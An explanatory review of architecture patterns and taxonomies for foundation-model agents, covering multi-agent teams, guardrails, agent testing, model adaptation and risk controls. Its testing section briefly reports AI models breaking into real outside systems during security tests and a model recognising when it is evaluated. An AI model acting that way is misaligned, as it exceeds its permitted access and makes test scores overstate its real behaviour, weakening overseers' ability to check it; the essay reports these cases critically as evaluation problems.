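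Execution records suggest that using several agents helps when a task divides naturally into parts. For a financial question, agents can research parts such as regulatory filings and news at the same time. In a Minecraft crafting task, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished in three turns. The coordinated team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

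Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation configurations on software and command-line tasks. They call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle. One exception was a set of office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9% and a debating team scored 66.4%. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so a single agent may now exceed the threshold on tasks that needed a team in 2025.

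These results support the catalogue's claim that a vote is more accurate than a single agent, at least for short answers that a program can count. The studies did not test the version in which agents vote on changes to a draft. Dividing work among agents helps when the work can be split up, but Liu and colleagues list only overhead and differing prices as drawbacks of role-based cooperation. They do not warn that a team may do worse than one agent.

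They list adaptability, explainability and critical thinking as the benefits of debate, so a loss in accuracy does not directly refute their claims. But the claim that arguing develops an agent's critical thinking for future tasks is doubtful, because a debate does not retrain the model and any lesson is lost unless the agent saves it in memory.

### Guardrails

Multimodal guardrails are checks that sit between the foundation model and every other component. They inspect text, images, audio and video going into and out of the model, and can block or change it. Lu and colleagues distinguish several types by location. Suppose a bank customer asks an agent to refund a fee. An input guardrail removes the account number from the message before the model receives it. A retrieval guardrail drops any document about another customer. If the model tries to issue the refund, an execution guardrail checks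 that refunds are on the list of permitted actions, and an output guardrail reviews the reply. Intermediate guardrails can check each step in between and may replace a model call with a prepared response.

Some guardrails apply fixed rules and others use AI. Llama Guard, one of the known uses, is itself a foundation model that Meta trained to recognise risky content. The drawbacks Liu and colleagues list are the cost of building and running the checks and the difficulty of explaining their decisions. They do not list errors, which are the more obvious problem with a check that relies on a model. A guardrail will refuse some legitimate refunds if it is strict and let some attacks through if it is lenient. The bank therefore still needs limits in the refund system itself, such as a maximum amount that the agent cannot override.

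### Testing agents

With an agent evaluator, developers define scenarios, metrics and expected outputs, then prepare test cases or have the evaluator generate them. They can test the whole agent or one component, both before release and while it is in use. Developers use the results, including near misses and cases at the edge of what the agent can handle, to improve both the agent and the tests. Liu and colleagues list two drawbacks: quality attributes are hard to quantify, and the quality of an evaluation depends on its test cases.

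*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) compared single agents with pairs of agents at operating microscopes. Both passed a similar share of 15 tests, but the single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. The single agents often failed because they completed a task without the exact tool or sequence of steps that the test required. A single pass rate cannot show whether that is a fault, because the answer depends on what the laboratory needs. Good results on the tests also did not necessarily carry over to new tasks.

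In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Better test questions would not have prevented this. An evaluator that tests agents with powerful tools also has to contain those agents, which the catalogue's entry does not discuss.

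The other problem is that models can recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can get a score that overstates how well it will behave in use, however carefully developers chose the cases. Testing an agent during real work reduces this problem, but developers then often have no expected answer to check the agent's answer against.

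### Choosing among the patterns

Liu and colleagues end the catalogue with a decision model, a diagram that links each design question to patterns and shows their strengths and drawbacks. Some patterns are alternatives, such as querying the model once or incrementally for a given purpose, or generating a plan with one path or several. Others work together. For example, an agent can combine self-reflection with human reflection, and any component can use retrieval. The three forms of cooperation can be used separately or combined, as when a team with assigned roles settles a disagreement by a vote.

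The diagram prescribes no order because the patterns belong to different components, which a team can design and build separately. A team with a good registry, for example, does not need to revisit it when adding guardrails. The patterns' drawbacks are harder to separate. If every answer in the nine-call debate also went through one round of self-reflection, at two more calls each, the total would rise to 27. The diagram shows the drawbacks of each pattern, but an architect has to work out their combined effect.

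The group has used some of the patterns in its own research projects. Prompt Sapper is a development environment for building services from chains of model calls. Its assistant uses a passive goal creator to draw out the user's requirements and a prompt/response optimiser to refine them and outline the chain. A registry tracks the available components. Universal Task Assistant helps people use mobile apps. It applies the proactive goal creator by capturing the phone's screen and identifying the buttons and other elements. It can then carry out the task.

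These projects show that the group could build four of the 18 patterns into working software, and that three of them could be combined in one product. Liu and colleagues do not compare either product with a version that lacks the patterns, and they report no measurements of accuracy, cost or development time. They also do not describe an architect using the decision model to choose patterns, so its usefulness to someone outside the group remains untested.

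## The taxonomies of design choices and their trade-offs

The catalogue covers the internal design of an agent, but an architect also has to decide which model to use, who runs it and how to keep a record of its work. In the system taxonomy, Lu and colleagues sort these decisions into three categories: the model, the architecture around it and risk control. They discuss how the options affect cost, accuracy and a group of properties they call responsible AI, which includes privacy, fairness, safety and accountability. For example, an insurer might want software that helps its staff handle claims.

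### Choosing and adapting a model

The insurer could train a conventional model for each task, such as one to spot forged invoices and another to estimate repair costs. A foundation model could handle both tasks, but using one introduces new design choices.

| Choice | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation model instead of conventional models | Less labour, and one model for many tasks | Harder to manage; training data may be biased or sensitive |
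| An external model instead of one built in-house | No training or upkeep, and often better accuracy | Little insight into the model; the provider may reuse customers' data |
| Specialised as well as general training data | Better accuracy in the field | More money and computing power |
| Fine-tuning instead of examples in the prompt | More training examples than a prompt can hold | Work that does not carry over to another model |
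| Distillation into a smaller model | Cheaper and faster to run | Some loss of ability, and the same lack of portability |

A company that builds its own model controls the training data and can use records that no competitor has. It also needs a great deal of money and expertise. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million just to start building its own models. A companion paper, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), adds a middle route, in which a company customises a model that someone else has trained but still has no control over the original training.

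Developers can train a model on general text first and then on specialised text, such as insurance documents, or on both in a single stage. A single stage may save time, but it requires more complex infrastructure and perhaps extra safeguards.

The cheapest way to adapt a finished model is to put examples in the prompt, such as three past claims with the correct decisions. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them, and retraining them all is very expensive. A technique called LoRA cuts the number to train by a factor of up to 10,000, which would leave about 17.5 million. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the large one. If the insurer later changes its base model, it can reuse the examples in its prompts but has to repeat the fine-tuning or distillation.

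### Building a system around the model

Lu and colleagues describe a foundation model as a software connector, a part that lets other parts work together. It can provide four services:

- **Communication:** the model reads a customer's letter, works out that a pipe has burst and passes this to the claims software.
- **Coordination:** it divides the claim into subtasks, picks other models to assess the photographs and the invoice, and sets the order.
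- **Conversion:** it turns the letter into a record with fixed fields.
- **Facilitation:** it makes the other parts work together more smoothly, for example by keeping logs or deciding which models to run locally.

Zhu and colleagues use HuggingGPT, the system that selects and runs other AI models, as their example for all four services. One model can therefore combine these roles, whereas most entries in the taxonomy are alternatives to each other.

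The next choice is how much direction staff must give the model. With ordinary prompting, they may have to ask for every step of a claim. An autonomous agent needs only the goal, but it may misinterpret what they want. With a hybrid agent, staff confirm the plan, which reduces that risk but takes some of their time.

The insurer can supply its internal documents in the prompt or let the system retrieve relevant passages. The January 2024 text of the taxonomy gives GPT-4's context window as 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. The following month, Google announced a model with a million-token window, which at the same ratio is more than 2,300 pages, enough for many company handbooks. Other leading providers have since matched it. The argument for retrieval now depends less on capacity than on cost, because the insurer pays to process the whole handbook each time it sends it. Lu and colleagues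 also expect retrieval to be more accurate, but they give no measurements.

Zhu and colleagues list four ways to arrange the models. A foundation model can work with conventional models, several foundation models can form a chain, several can do the same task in parallel, or one very large model can do almost everything. The companion paper compares the chain with the single large model. In a chain, the insurer can replace the model that reads photographs without changing the rest, but it has to learn the strengths and limits of each model. A single large model may perform better because it learns from text, images and other data together. But it is harder to maintain, and few providers may offer a substitute.

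Deployment choices include the model's size, location and connection. Large models are more capable, while small ones can run on a phone. If the model runs on a server, the provider maintains it and can monitor and restrict its use. A model on the device responds faster and can work offline, for example when an assessor visits a flooded house with no signal.

### Controlling risk

Lu and colleagues divide risk controls into those that act on the model and those that act on the system around it. Model-level controls include training on human ratings of the model's answers, checks on the sources and biases of the training data, and adversarial testing, in which experts try to provoke bad answers. OpenAI had more than 50 experts test GPT-4 this way. An insurer that rents a model can run adversarial tests itself, but has to leave the other two controls to the provider.

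The organisation building the system has more control at system level, where it can add guardrails, monitor risk continuously and decide how much of the system's working to show. Showing the steps may help users trust the result but can expose private data or trade secrets. A verifier can also check each answer before a customer sees it. A human verifier may make answers more accurate but is slow, expensive and possibly biased. An AI verifier depends on the quality of its knowledge and may be unable to explain its verdict. Using both is more reliable in principle but takes more work to build and run. The taxonomy's example of an AI verifier is a blockchain smart contract, which is an odd choice because a smart contract is a program that enforces fixed rules and need not involve any AI.

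Other controls help investigators after something has gone wrong, such as when the system rejects a valid claim. A black box recorder keeps the model's inputs and outputs in a log that nobody can alter. A co-versioning registry shows which versions of the base model and the fine-tuned model were in use together. An AI bill of materials lists the parts from outside suppliers and the source of each. The taxonomy lists no drawbacks for these tools, but an unalterable log of insurance claims would make a customer's medical details difficult to delete.

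The group used several of these controls in a chatbot that helps scientists assess the risks of their AI projects. The companion paper describes it as a GPT-4 system that retrieves material from an incident database, refuses irrelevant questions and records every conversation. A human expert can review and edit its answers. Lu and colleagues conclude from this one example that their architecture is complete and usable. The chatbot is even weaker evidence than the two outside systems they used to check the agent architecture, because it is their own.

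### Components that models may absorb

In the companion paper, Lu and colleagues also predict that foundation models will gradually take over the work of the software around them, which would affect any list of components. The July 2024 version describes existing systems as many narrow AI models combined with ordinary software. Lu and colleagues expected that within five years, one foundation model would connect fewer narrow models with that software. Within ten, they expected a chain of foundation models or a single very large one to do most of the work. They point to Tesla's attempt to build a driving system in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions.

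Zhu and colleagues call this difficulty a "moving boundary". The insurer might build a separate model to assess photographs of damage, then find that the next foundation model can do the same job. Sometimes a new model will take over only part of a component's work. They therefore advise architects to give each component a small responsibility, so that it can be removed without disturbing the others. Two established patterns help with this. A microkernel is a small, stable core with replaceable parts around it, and an adapter lets existing components communicate with a new one. However, many small components have to exchange more messages, and the whole system becomes harder to understand.

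The connector stage came sooner than the timetable suggests. HuggingGPT already worked this way in 2023, and agents that call outside tools are now common. Models also now do some of the step-by-step reasoning that developers once had to prompt for. But the amount of software outside the model has not clearly shrunk, and the popularity of the Model Context Protocol suggests that models are using more of it.

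Lu and colleagues expect the model to eventually absorb most components, including those for monitoring and audit. The claim is least convincing for monitoring and audit. A black box recorder is useful because it is independent of the model, and an investigator could not rely on a record that the model generated about itself.

Absorption makes a fixed classification outdated because some options stop being choices for the architect, and others remain but have different drawbacks. Researchers can add new options to the hierarchy in the group's agent taxonomy without changing the main categories, but somebody still has to remove old options and reassess the rest.

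### The agent taxonomy and its ratings

The revised version of *A Taxonomy of Architecture Options for Foundation Model-based Agents*, from September 2026, classifies 74 design options drawn from 66 studies. Eleven categories cover what an agent does, such as planning, memory and reflection, and nine qualities describe how well it does it. Three of the qualities are easy to confuse. A reliable agent works correctly under normal conditions, a robust one copes with bad or unexpected input, and a resilient one recovers from failure.

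Zhou and colleagues searched seven databases and had 1,588 papers after applying the first filters and removing duplicates. Further screening left 640. They scored these on a quality checklist, kept 55, and found 11 more by following citations. Of the final 66 studies, 14 had not been peer reviewed.

One researcher then recorded what each study reported about the effects of its design, and a second checked the resulting ratings, which run from ++ (strong positive effect) to -- (strong negative effect). An option could get a ++ if several studies had either demonstrated a large benefit or argued strongly for it, so a rating can reflect the opinions of several designers without any measurement. Where studies disagreed, the rating followed the more common view.

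The selection rules made this more likely because they excluded studies that mainly measured an agent's performance on a software engineering task rather than proposed a new design. Those studies may have had some of the best evidence about what the options do.

Zhou and colleagues explain three of the ratings in detail:

| Option | Rated ++ | Rated -- |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-path plan generator | Robustness, usability | Maintainability |
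| Memory in plain language | Responsible AI, usability | Performance |
| Memory as embeddings | Performance | Responsible AI, usability |

An agent with several possible plans can switch when one fails, which explains the rating for robustness. But it may follow a different plan each time, so developers find its faults hard to reproduce. This is a reasonable warning, although a single-path planner can also behave differently from run to run if the model's answers vary.

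The memory ratings depend on whether people or the agent must read the stored information. People can read notes in plain language and see what the agent relied on, but the agent needs more computing power to process them. The agent can search embeddings much faster, but these are lists of numbers that people cannot interpret. An architect can often have both advantages by storing the readable text beside the embeddings and using the embeddings to find passages. Zhou and colleagues cite GITM, a Minecraft agent whose memory combines plain language and embeddings.

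The performance rating is the hardest to interpret because it uses a single symbol for both accuracy and efficiency. That symbol cannot show that an option makes an agent more accurate but slower.

### The audit analyst

To show how an architect would use the ratings, Zhou and colleagues work through the design of an agent that checks company accounts against regulations. The agent must be reliable, here meaning it must not invent findings, and auditable, so that lawyers can trace every decision. Speed matters less because the agent can process records in batches.

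1. **Planning.** Multi-path planning may succeed more often but scores badly on maintainability, because parallel lines of reasoning are hard to reproduce in an audit. The architect chooses a single path and has the agent verify its own work.
2. **Coordination.** In a centralised system, a manager agent dictates each step to the others. In a federated one, it assigns goals and collects results, but the other agents decide how to do their work. The architect chooses federated coordination to avoid a bottleneck with thousands of documents and to keep sensitive data inside separate agents.
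3. **Memory.** An agent that relied only on its context window might forget audit rules during a long session. The architect adds long-term memory, for example in a vector database, and accepts a more complex system.

The resulting design uses single-path planning, federated coordination and long-term memory. It is sensible, but the ratings do not fully support it. Federated coordination was chosen for performance and security, but the ratings as printed are neutral for it on both and positive for centralised coordination.

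Reliability would have been a better reason, since federated coordination scores positively on it and centralised coordination negatively. However, federated coordination also scores negatively on maintainability, the quality just used to rule out multi-path planning. The choice of memory has a similar problem. A vector database stores embeddings, which have the worst possible rating for responsible AI, a quality that includes explainability. Another architect with the same priorities could use the same ratings to justify centralised coordination and memory in plain language. The ratings help organise the discussion, but the architect's own priorities decide the outcome.

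### The expert survey and its limits

Zhou and colleagues asked six experts from universities and six from industry to assess the work. On a five-point scale, the taxonomy averaged 4.63 for completeness and 4.59 for correctness. The matrix of ratings averaged 4.17 for clarity and 4.58 for usefulness. The questionnaire measured "correctness" by asking whether the categories were clear and well structured, so an expert could give a high score and still think that an option was in the wrong place.

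The experts also commented on whether the categories overlapped, pointing to planning and action, and to reliability, robustness and resilience. Zhou and colleagues take these comments as support for drawing the distinctions carefully, but the comments could equally mean that architects will find the categories hard to apply.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the experts judged the matrix as a whole and did not check each rating. The matrix has several hundred cells, and the survey took an estimated 20 to 40 minutes. Zhou and colleagues also asked the experts to apply the matrix to a team of agents that analyses customer reviews, but they do not report how well the experts did. Several experts suggested additions, such as numerical estimates, a separate rating for cost and ways to reduce the drawbacks.

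The review behind the ratings excluded engineering blogs, code repositories and other industry sources, although the 2024 version had drawn on some of them. The ratings may therefore describe research prototypes better than commercial agents. GPT-4o helped screen the papers. A researcher reviewed its results at each round, but nobody audited a sample of the rejected papers to see how many it had wrongly excluded.

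Zhou and colleagues reply that the ratings are general starting points that show the likely direction of an effect, not its size. They call them "falsifiable hypotheses" for other researchers to test. This is fair, and more modest than their claim elsewhere that the framework is a practical handbook. But even the direction can depend on the task. Kim and colleagues found that central coordination helped with financial analysis but did harm in Minecraft, so no single rating could be right in both cases.

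### An alternative from systems theory

Dao and colleagues object that existing collections of agent patterns lack theory and are hard to implement. They cite the pattern catalogue, which they call "CSIRO's catalogue", and the agent reference architecture, but their criticism does not mention either taxonomy. In a comparison of earlier work, however, they credit the catalogue with specific patterns, a link to classic software patterns and attention to the design of the whole system.

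Their alternative starts from the functions that an agent needs and divides it into five subsystems:

| Subsystem | Function |
|---|---|
| Perception and grounding | Turns raw input into information the agent can use |
| Reasoning and world model | Keeps a picture of the situation and decides what to do |
| Action execution | Carries out the plan |
| Learning and adaptation | Uses the results to improve later decisions |
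| Communication between agents (optional) | Exchanges requests and information with other agents |

Dao and colleagues place their 12 patterns at the points where these subsystems interact. One, the Integrator, checks incoming information before it reaches the reasoning subsystem. If an insurer's agent misreads a £900 repair bill as £90,000, the Integrator should catch the mistake before the agent plans a payment. A guardrail from the catalogue could filter the same input, but Dao and colleagues explain in more detail than the catalogue where the check belongs and which parts it connects.

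When Dao and colleagues apply the scheme to ReAct, they find that it has no way to validate observations, recover reliably from errors or learn over the long term, and they add patterns for each. This analysis on paper shows that the scheme can help an architect look for gaps, but it doesn't show that the additions would improve ReAct. They describe the framework as "primarily conceptual" and warn that some patterns could add complexity and require more computation.

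The theory also plays a smaller part than the criticism implies, because they drew the patterns partly from solutions that recur in the literature, much as Liu and colleagues did. Their scheme is no better tested, either. The CSIRO group at least built some of its patterns into working software and asked outside experts about its agent taxonomy.

Researchers in this area often check designs only on paper. In *A Functional Software Reference Architecture for LLM-Integrated Systems*, Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared their design with three open-source systems and found a counterpart for most components. Two of the three systems had no guardrail, but the comparison could not show whether they needed one.
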